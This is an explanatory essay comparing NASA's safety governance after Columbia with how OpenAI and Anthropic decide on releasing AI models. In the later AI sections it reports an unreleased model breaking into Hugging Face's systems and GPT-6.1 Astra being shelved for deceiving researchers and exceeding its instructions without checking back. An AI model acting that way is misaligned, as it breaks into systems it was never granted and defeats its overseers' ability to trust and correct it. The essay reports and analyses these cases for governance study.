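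The auditors questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorized additional flights before it was certain they would take place. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists the six recommendations, all of which NASA accepted. One was to delay payments until Starliner was certified, and another was to give NASA access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes.

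NASA can usefully put pressure on a company by delaying payment, which it could not do with its own shuttle program. But the people who manage the contract control payment, and they may also be anxious to keep the supplier in business. If payment required certification, and certification required the technical authorities' agreement, an engineer's refusal would cost Boeing money even though the engineer didn't control the budget.

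### Did the return decision prove the system?

In August 2024, engineers raised doubts about a damaged spacecraft, senior officials heard them, and NASA kept its astronauts out of it despite a major contractor's objections. In 2003, managers had refused even to request pictures of Columbia's wing. The contrast could be read as evidence that the reforms after Columbia worked.

The investigation supports the decision but gives much less support to the system that produced it. The same agency, with the same technical authorities, had approved the launch less than three months earlier.

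| | Launch in June | Return in August |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the thrusters | Failures on two uncrewed flights, and tests that pointed to overheating | Five failures during one approach, and new ground tests |
| Alternative to using Starliner | Delay the test flight again | Bring the crew home on Crew Dragon |
| Main cost of refusing | More delay for the program and Boeing | A much longer stay in orbit, and public embarrassment |
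| Decision | Accept the risk | Keep the crew off |

By August the evidence was stronger, and NASA had another way to bring the crew home. Either might have been enough to change the decision without the technical authorities. A better test of their independence would be a case in which the evidence was still disputed, refusing would cause a long delay, and the program wanted to go ahead. The June launch, which NASA went ahead with, was much closer to that case.

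NASA could not be expected to have certainty before this flight, because it was a test. NASA requires a crewed test before it certifies a spacecraft for regular missions, so astronauts have to fly at some point on a vehicle with unanswered questions. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. But these reasons do not excuse leaving the heat problem unresolved after two flights with thruster failures, because NASA knew about the problem and could have done more tests on the ground.

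So the system failed at the launch decision, though it is hard to say exactly how. The technical authorities may have agreed to a risk that others had described badly, in which case better information would help. Or they may have understood the risk and thought it acceptable, in which case NASA would need people more willing to refuse. Either way, NASA already had enough formal power, since it could have kept its astronauts off Starliner in June just as it did in August.

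### The next flights

NASA replaced some of the Commercial Crew Program's leaders soon after the investigation came out, according to the Miami Herald. It also changed the program's governance to clarify roles during missions, Spaceflight Now (2026) reported. Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until NASA had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

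On September 28, 2026, NASA and Boeing said that the next Starliner would carry only cargo and would launch in December or January. Astronauts would not fly until mid-2028, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Emily B gave January 2027 as the current date for the cargo flight. Boeing has added barriers and heat-conducting parts to keep the thrusters cooler, and changed the software so the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, the new design ran about 100 degrees Fahrenheit cooler.

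NASA still badly wants a second company that can fly its astronauts. The International Space Station is due to retire in 2030, SpaceX plans to phase out Crew Dragon, and NASA hopes to send astronauts to commercial stations afterward. Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's work in low Earth orbit, said that certifying Starliner was important for both the current station and the commercial ones. These are sensible reasons to keep working with Boeing, but similar reasons led the program to accept too much risk before.

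The valves will be a good test of whether that has changed. Boeing is redesigning the part that bulged in the service module's thrusters, and it plans to fly the new version for the first time on the crewed flight in 2028. NASA's engineers would have to judge it from ground tests, and one of the investigation's lessons was that Starliner's earlier ground tests had not represented flight conditions well enough. If the engineers are not convinced, they could ask for another uncrewed flight first, which would probably mean another delay.

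## How independence erodes

Independence erodes when officials become less free to object even though the rules protecting them have not changed. A chief engineer may keep the power to refuse a waiver but take on a second job managing the program's schedule, lose the specialists who would have tested the part, or see a colleague suffer for refusing. These changes are harder to notice than Griffin's replacement of the warrant holders in 2006, which NASA carried out openly, so critics could read the new rules and argue against them. NASA has faced all three problems since 2017, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

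### One person in two jobs

The Government Accountability Office's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) reported that two people in a NASA headquarters division held technical authority over three programs while also helping to manage them. The division managed all three programs, which were building the Space Launch System rocket, the Orion capsule and the ground equipment at Kennedy as parts of NASA's next system for sending people to the Moon. NASA expected the programs to cost almost $24 billion.

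The engineering technical authority also directed the office that integrated the three programs' hardware and software, and the safety technical authority was also the division's safety manager. Both therefore had to solve technical problems within a budget and a schedule, then judge independently whether the solutions were good enough. At a major design review in 2016, they evaluated the areas they managed, which the auditors called "grading their own homework" and which NASA's guidance on technical authority had ruled out.

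The auditors compared this with the shuttle program, where the Columbia board had found that giving one person both center and program roles confused responsibility and created conflicts of interest. The safety official at Johnson who held four roles was one example. Gehman told the auditors that NASA should protect technical authority from cost and schedule pressure even while a vehicle was in development.

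NASA defended the arrangement, saying that someone with no program duties would know too little to be useful and might slow the work down, and that ignoring cost and schedule was unrealistic. The technical authority side reviewed the two officials' performance, and anyone who disagreed with them could formally dissent. NASA's main argument was that it had chosen the right people.

The point about knowledge is the strongest, but it does not justify giving the engineer a second job in management. An engineer can attend a program's meetings and study its data every day without being responsible for its budget. The program manager can also explain the consequences of a delay, so the engineer does not have to manage the schedule to understand them. Separate performance reviews protect the engineer from an angry program manager, but the engineer still wants to finish the management job on time.

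NASA's chief engineer and chief of safety told GAO that the two roles inherently conflicted, although they had great confidence in the people holding them. The division's own officials admitted that the arrangement did not fit NASA's governance framework. In January 2013, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had warned that technical authority was working largely because NASA had appointed strong people, and that weaker appointments could increase the risk. In 2017, however, a panel official told GAO that she had no concerns about the division's approach.

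The auditors established that the conflict existed but did not identify a bad decision it had caused. They recommended separating the jobs anyway, because NASA was relying on two people's character instead of an institutional safeguard. NASA partly agreed and proposed moving the engineering role to someone else as the programs began testing their systems together, but its reply did not address the safety role. GAO closed the recommendation after NASA separated the engineering jobs in February 2018 and the safety jobs in March 2019.

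NASA therefore reversed this case of erosion before the new rocket first flew in 2022. It helped that auditors could see the problem by comparing two job descriptions, and that they kept the recommendation open until NASA had dealt with both posts.

In May 2026, NASA combined two jobs at a higher level when associate administrator Amit Kshatriya also became chief engineer. In a letter to staff published by NASA, Isaacman wrote that the reorganization would separate authority over "preparing and supporting the workforce" from authority over carrying out missions. Scott Pace, a senior NASA official under Griffin, told SpacePolicyOnline that the changes looked reasonable and reflected "many past lessons learned."

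The conflict is less direct than in 2017, since the mission directorates now report to Isaacman. But combining the posts removed a second opinion from the chain of appeal without requiring any change to NASA's written rules.

The chief engineer's office also has only an acting deputy, Christina Koch, who was appointed after a retirement, according to Dodson. NASA still lists a separate chief of safety and mission assurance.

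### Fewer people to ask

An engineer who is paid and supervised separately from a program still needs colleagues who can check the program's analysis. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote in its 2025 annual report that "personnel departed NASA at a rate not seen in years," according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Budget cuts had led NASA to freeze hiring and offer incentives to retire. The panel expected the workforce to fall to roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, and worried about NASA's ability to oversee complex risks.

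Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland lost 40 percent of its workforce in 2025 while consolidating its buildings. Losses on that scale can weaken technical review. Suppose, for example, that a center has 20 specialties with three experts in each, and every expert has a 40 percent chance of leaving.

| Experts left in a specialty | Expected number of specialties |
|---|---|
| Three | About 4 |
| Two | About 9 |
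| One | About 6 |
| None | About 1 |

The center would still have most of its experts, but about seven of its 20 specialties would have one expert or none. If the only specialist left had designed the part, a chief engineer who needed an independent opinion on relaxing a requirement would have to find someone at another center or go without a proper check. Real losses could be worse than in this example, because retirement incentives are likely to attract the most experienced people.

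Concerned about Goddard, Congress ordered an outside study in January 2026, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* (2026). The study team visited the campus, interviewed staff at all levels and consulted outside experts. *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard’s Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reports that the loss of staff and rapid consolidation had compromised the center's ability to manage future missions safely and successfully.

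The finding about safety is an expert judgment based partly on interviews, unlike the 40 percent loss, which was measured. *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026) reported NASA employees' testimony that abrupt relocations had left them without equipment and staff they needed to build spacecraft. Those employees knew their labs firsthand, but the changes they described had disrupted their own work. Goddard is best known for scientific spacecraft, so its losses are only indirect evidence about the engineers who review crewed flights.

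NASA's press secretary, Bethany Stevens, said in July 2025 that any reductions "will be designed to protect safety-critical roles" (Chang, 2025, *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent*). Those roles are hard to protect when people leave voluntarily. NASA can decline to offer an engineer money to retire, but it cannot stop the engineer from taking another job. It may also be unclear in advance which roles are critical. Few people would have included experts in the Crater damage model before foam struck Columbia.

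Isaacman has since promised to rebuild NASA's technical skills. In its May 2026 announcement, NASA ruled out layoffs and said it would hire some contractors as civil servants and bring in more interns. This could reverse some of the loss of in-house knowledge that worried the Columbia board. But interns will need years to replace retired specialists, and moving a contractor onto NASA's payroll does not add an engineer to the project. Some of the new civil servants might also have to review work by their former employers.

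Much of NASA's technical authority passes through its center directors, so the engineers who remain also need their directors' support. In May 2026, Isaacman made Brian Hughes director of Kennedy, where NASA prepares and launches its crewed rockets. SpacePolicyOnline reported that Hughes had no aerospace background and had led President Trump's campaign in Florida. A director without technical experience might defer to the center's engineers, which could give them more freedom. But if a program appealed an engineer's refusal, Hughes would have to decide whether to support the engineer, and he couldn't check the analysis himself.

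### Dissent without a name

On July 21, 2025, current and former NASA employees published the Voyager Declaration, a letter to Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, who had just become NASA's acting Administrator as well. Stand Up for Science, a group that supported the signers, hosts the full text as *The NASA Voyager Declaration*. Most of the letter opposed cuts to missions, research, grants and staff, but its first objection was to any change in technical authority "driven by anything other than safety and mission assurance."

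The signers were responding to a June 25 staff meeting where, they wrote, leaders had suggested that technical authority would change. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Looking at Organizational Change Amid Workforce and Budget Cutbacks* (2025) described the meeting, which was closed to the public but soon leaked. Acting Administrator Janet Petro and other leaders told staff that they would have to adapt as NASA was reshaped. The signers feared that NASA would alter technical authority to prepare for budget cuts. They also accused NASA of promoting "organizational silence" and turning away from the lessons of Columbia.

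They called the letter a formal dissent and quoted NASA's own policy against retribution. They sent it straight to Duffy because he was the last step in the chain of technical authority and their complaints concerned the whole agency. But formal dissent works best on a specific decision, such as whether to fly with a worn valve. The letter combined many disputes, some about White House policies, and nobody at NASA ranked above Duffy to hear an appeal.

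Many of the signers also withheld their names, so NASA could not send them the individual written answers its dissent process requires. Scientific American (2025) counted 287 signers at publication, 156 of them anonymous. The later copy has 363 signers, 180 of them unlisted. The signers blamed a "culture of fear of retaliation."

About half the signers chose to stay anonymous, which adds evidence from their behavior to their testimony. They had a reason to be careful even if no one at NASA had threatened them. Scientific American reported that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had put more than 100 employees on leave after they signed a similar letter. After employees at the National Institutes of Health signed one, by contrast, their director said he wanted to encourage respectful dissent.

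The numbers don't measure how common the fear was. People who sign a protest letter are not a random sample of employees, and even if every signer had still worked at NASA, they would have made up less than 3 percent of its staff. People may also be afraid to criticize a president's budget but willing to tell a program manager that a valve is unsafe.

In February 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel published its view that open retaliation over a safety concern was very unlikely at NASA. Most of the year's departures came later, so both the panel and the signers could have been right. A repeated, anonymous survey asking engineers whether they had held back a technical objection would be better evidence than either group's view.

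### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA owns the Orion capsule, so it did not depend on a company for access to its own crew's spacecraft, as it did with Starliner. During the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, pieces of charred material broke off Orion's heat shield as the capsule returned from the Moon. Engineers had expected the material to wear away more evenly. NASA later concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it.

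NASA decided to fly Artemis II's four astronauts with the heat shield already on their capsule and to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. In a 2025 assessment quoted by the space writer Leonard David, NASA's inspector general wrote that an approach relying on a less severe return path was technically feasible but complex and dependent on successful tests, and that it "does not retire the heat shield risk for Artemis III." The extra testing had delayed every Artemis mission, starting with Artemis II.

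Those delays are evidence against the simplest account of decline, in which NASA always puts schedule first. NASA spent a long time studying the damage before it put a crew on board. But its decision to fly with the same part after studying the problem resembles its 2006 decision about the shuttle's foam ramps. Griffin could plan for Discovery's crew to shelter on the space station, whereas the Artemis II crew had nowhere to wait and no other spacecraft to bring them home. Anyone who thought the shield was unsafe therefore had to stop the mission before it left for the Moon.

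In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel expressed "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks," according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. Its only recommendation for Artemis II was that the flight readiness review examine whether the mission management team was ready. Zimmerman's hostile opinion piece, *NASA’s corrupt Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, accused the panel of ignoring Orion's damaged shield, but an accusation of corruption is not evidence that the shield was unsafe. The panel's confidence is better informed, but it is a judgment about NASA's process rather than a test result.

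Under NASA's rules, the technical authorities had to agree to the remaining risk. The NESC worked on the heat shield, but it could only advise. Nobody objected when Kshatriya asked for dissent at the March readiness review. The unanimous poll could mean that the technical authorities found the tests convincing, or that they had doubts they did not think worth pressing so late.

Artemis II flew around the Moon and returned its crew safely in April. Like Discovery's safe return in 2006, this is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. The condition of the heat shield is a better test of NASA's explanation. If the new return path worked as engineers intended, the shield should have lost much less material than it did on Artemis I, and lost it in the places they predicted.

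### Decline or recovery?

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) concentrated on leadership, risk management and safety culture. A year later, the panel named technical authority among the sources of NASA's biggest challenges. In a NASA press release, the panel's chair, Susan Helms, also praised the agency's "impressive efforts in 2025" to improve how it managed risk "despite turbulence." NASA chose that quotation, but the panel was also willing to criticize the agency's most important mission.

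The panel concluded that NASA could not carry out Artemis III safely as planned. The mission was supposed to land astronauts near the Moon's South Pole with a new lander, new spacesuits and a method of refueling in space that nobody had yet demonstrated. Two days after the report came out, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program, including making Artemis III a flight in Earth orbit to practice docking with the landers.

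An outside warning appears to have changed a major decision, although SpaceQ reported that Isaacman suggested the timing was a coincidence because NASA had already been discussing the changes. Either way, NASA gave up an early Moon landing to reduce the risk, which is good evidence that safety concerns can still affect its plans. After the change, Artemis III will not test Orion's heat shield at the speed of a return from the Moon, so the inspector general's warning about that mission probably now applies to Artemis IV.

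The strongest evidence of decline is the loss of staff, because NASA can count the people who left. The evidence that employees have become more afraid to object is weaker and comes mostly from their own accounts. NASA has shown that it can restore independence after losing it, since it fixed the conflict between technical and management jobs that auditors found in one division in 2017. But that repair did not prevent a similar problem higher up, where NASA gave its chief engineer a second job in 2026.

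By October 2026, the panel was worried about Artemis IV, which was now planned as the program's first crewed Moon landing. Its members praised Isaacman for many of his changes but said they would recommend that NASA re-examine the mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). NASA required only one uncrewed landing test, after which the lander would restart its engine. The lander did not have to take off and return to lunar orbit before astronauts depended on it to do so. Isaacman wanted the landing to happen before Trump left office in January 2029.

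An engineer who thought a full takeoff test was essential could not force one by refusing a waiver, because NASA had never made the test a requirement. The engineer would have to persuade a technical authority not to accept the remaining risk. If the program appealed, the dispute could go to Kshatriya and then to Isaacman, who have both been working to keep Artemis on schedule.

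## Who can stop the release of an AI model

NASA's Administrator makes the final decision in disputes and is responsible for the schedule as well as for safety. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that decision falls to a chief executive who also has to bring in revenue and keep up with competitors. A release decision can be about offering a model to the public, or about using it inside the company before any customer sees it.

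Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a safety framework for these decisions. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all have one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to set up internal and external oversight. A company can intend to have oversight without giving anyone the power to refuse a release. METR also notes that each policy is unique, so Google DeepMind's or Meta's chain of command can't be inferred from OpenAI's.

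### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, it reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

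OpenAI staff test each covered model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership," meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. That person accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'"

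In a hypothetical case, a new model is good enough at hacking to reach the High threshold. OpenAI's monitoring software catches 90 of 100 test attempts to misuse the model, but the advisory group wants it to catch 99 and recommends a six-week delay to improve it. The chief executive can accept the delay, or can release the model without the group's agreement, either by deciding that 90 is enough or by acting before the group finishes its review.

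The group's objection is therefore weaker than one that can be appealed, because it does not delay the release. The group resembles the NESC, whose advice the shuttle program could ignore. The group's one firmer power is the final say on whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and provides the resources for safety work. As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides whether to make them. A chief executive who dislikes a refusal can overrule it, change the requirement behind it or decline to reappoint the people who made it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls on OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group.

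### The board above the chief executive

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved," according to a February update on the company's safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Under the framework published two months later, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is the closest thing OpenAI has to a binding veto, because the chief executive cannot overrule the board.

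The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the business, and its only duty is to OpenAI's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wrote that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. The campaigners are right to be cautious, because the framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require it to approve each release. The committee therefore has to learn of a problem early enough to step in.

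A company's board may not have long to decide whether to stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Directors who meet occasionally would find it hard to examine the evidence behind every launch at that pace, and would depend on the chief executive's staff to tell them which launches needed their attention.

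### Anthropic's officer, its Trust and the dropped pause

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, kept a post called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive together judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were adequate. Staff could report violations of the policy to the officer anonymously. The officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because the officer shared in the decision, but to refuse, the officer would have had to go against their own chief executive.

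According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, from 2023, also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

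The argument against pausing alone is partly right. One company's pause doesn't stop its competitors from releasing models, and it may reduce the company's influence over how the technology develops. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The argument is also a better reason to continue training models in general than to release a particular dangerous one, because the company would add to the danger itself by releasing it.

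OpenAI's framework has a narrower provision for the same problem. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Dropping the pause commitment also weakened anyone at Anthropic who might want to stop a release. Before, a safety official could have pointed to the commitment and made the chief executive explain why the company was breaking it. Now the official has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

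Anthropic has given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's original plan, under which five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would elect a majority of its board within four years. According to Anthropic's record of changes to its policy, the Trust has had the power since April 29, 2026, to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

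None of these new powers lets the trustees stop a release. They could elect directors who would stop one, but that takes much longer than a launch. The right to approve reviewers may matter more from day to day, since a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid the harshest ones.

The table compares the two companies. Where it gives Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company may have changed the arrangement since.

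| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own staff, with outside testers when it thinks a model needs them | Its own staff, with commitments to third-party audits |
| Who judges the results | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) |
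| Who can overrule | The board | The board, with a majority elected by the Trust under the original plan |
| Who appoints and pays the safety staff | Chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group and funds the work | The company, though the Trust approves outside reviewers |
| What a dissenter can do | Report a concern, and ask for a summary of the test results | Report a violation anonymously (2025) |
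| Whether internal use needs approval | Yes, for major new agents | The original pause covered development, but Anthropic dropped it |

OpenAI employees have a right to see a summary of the tests and the advisory group's recommendation, though OpenAI can limit this for highly sensitive information. This access is useful because it is hard to object to a decision without knowing the evidence. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to investigate reports that someone has broken the framework's rules. But an employee may think a release is a mistake even though everyone has followed the rules, and the framework has no procedure like NASA's formal dissent for taking that disagreement to the board.

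### Danger before release

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A committee that only approved public releases would have had no opportunity to prevent the breach.

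OpenAI's framework covers some models before release, including important agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), even if only staff will use them. A model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. These rules depend on someone recognizing in time how capable the model is, which OpenAI did not do with the model that escaped.

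A second case that summer tested the strictest rule in the framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls, and let the rest continue.

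OpenAI could argue that failing to rule out an ability is different from finding it, and that the new controls count as the safeguards the rule called for. The first argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, in which the company said it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The second may be right, but the people who wanted to continue the work also decided whether the new controls were good enough.

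On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI released the same day, described stronger safeguards, and Constantin reported that they were expensive. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20 percent more computing power and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing before any customer had the model, so it would be unfair to treat the rewrite simply as loosening an inconvenient rule.

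OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing a major training run. The paper calls full safety cases, which are structured arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is still writing the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The protections for internal deployment are close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

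### The model OpenAI shelved

Also on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, added that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

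OpenAI's decision to give up a launch that was weeks away is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a release at a leading AI company. The model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Deception is not one of the three abilities that OpenAI's framework tracks most closely, but it still counts for a model with High or Critical abilities, because OpenAI must then show that its safeguards would work even if the model tried to undermine them.

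The case is weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. Jain gave the reasons in public, but under the framework the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. If the safety staff recommended shelving the model and the chief executive agreed, the case did not test the staff's independence. NASA's decision to bring Starliner home without its crew was unanimous, so it did not test anyone's independence either.

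Refusing also cost OpenAI less than it might have. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and Sol and Luna had come out the week before, so customers already had new models to use. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a business that pays for an AI agent does not want one that lies about its work or opens applications without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that made hacking much easier. The company would then lose the sales, while most of the benefit of refusing would go to people who had never bought anything from it.

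Ray reported that Jain said OpenAI wanted its work on models to be safe inside the company as well as after a public launch. That is the right standard after the Hugging Face breach. Canceling a public launch does not by itself keep a model away from the company's own staff and systems.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

Five days later, David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He wanted the leading companies to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant.

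Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. Robinson had already granted that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each problem, so the reply does not address his objection to finding the problems after release.

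The approach has an advantage, because some faults appear only when many people use a model, and a company can learn from small early failures how to prevent larger ones. It works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from. Robinson's point is strongest for the abilities in OpenAI's own framework, where one failure could kill thousands of people.

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety lead, repeated to NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He was in a good position to know how OpenAI prepared for launches, but he had just left in protest. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which counts against the simplest version of his complaint. His complaint and that decision are compatible if OpenAI stops a model that fails its tests but does not leave enough time between launches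 to find the less obvious faults.

NASA's chief engineer had to sign the certificate of flight readiness, and could cross out a line on it. OpenAI's framework requires a safety report, but it gives the person responsible for writing the report no similar authority, so the company can release a model without that person's consent.

That summer OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether the company's models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and gave the work to other groups (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)). *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this was part of a restructuring before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI had hired the team's leader from Anthropic five months before it dissolved the team.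 Spreading the testers around the company could put them closer to the people who build the models. It could also leave them working for managers with a launch date to meet, and no rule in the Preparedness Framework prevents that.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out. The act lets the company choose who makes the decision and does not require anyone independent of management to agree.

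The act helps dissenters by requiring large developers to give employees who work on the gravest risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and to share those reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A warning can then reach the directors even if the chief executive doesn't want to hear it. But the directors might not see a report for almost three months, and OpenAI launched three models in September 2026 alone.

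Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both this code and the California act. The framework counts a risk as severe if one incident could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework also states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight of the largest risks to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

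To explain who decides whether the risk is too high, however, the legal document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI therefore considers these laws compatible with letting the chief executive overrule the safety group.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from the companies. Outsiders have examined the models more than the decisions to release them. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside tests only when it thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible. OpenAI's own testing found the reported failures in GPT-6.1 Astra.

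A company's progress reports need the same care, because it can truthfully report that it has launched a project long before the project makes any model safer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its safety goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious research projects. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

An outside tester can find out whether a model helps with hacking, but not whether the safety staff opposed its release. OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. It promises to publish its own reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation. If it published both, outsiders could count how often the chief executive had overruled the group and see whether those models later caused trouble.

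## Would NASA's arrangement work for AI releases

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model without the agreement of the company's safety group. If OpenAI copied NASA, that group would have to agree to any release that fell short of a safety requirement, unless someone senior enough overruled its refusal. Several writers have proposed something like this, but few discuss what NASA did after Columbia.

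### Proposals for a power to refuse

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed it but worried that it had no veto points. He wanted four groups to sign off on any risky release: the testing team, the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board. Each would also have a "big red button" for emergencies. The four sign-offs resemble the three keys that a task force proposed for the shuttle in 2002.

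Mowshowitz argued that such a system would have prevented the Challenger launch, where engineers could only advise, but that depends on who held the veto. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first recommended against launching, and then its managers overruled its engineers and reversed the recommendation. A company veto would therefore have failed, though the engineers might have stopped the launch if they had held the veto themselves.

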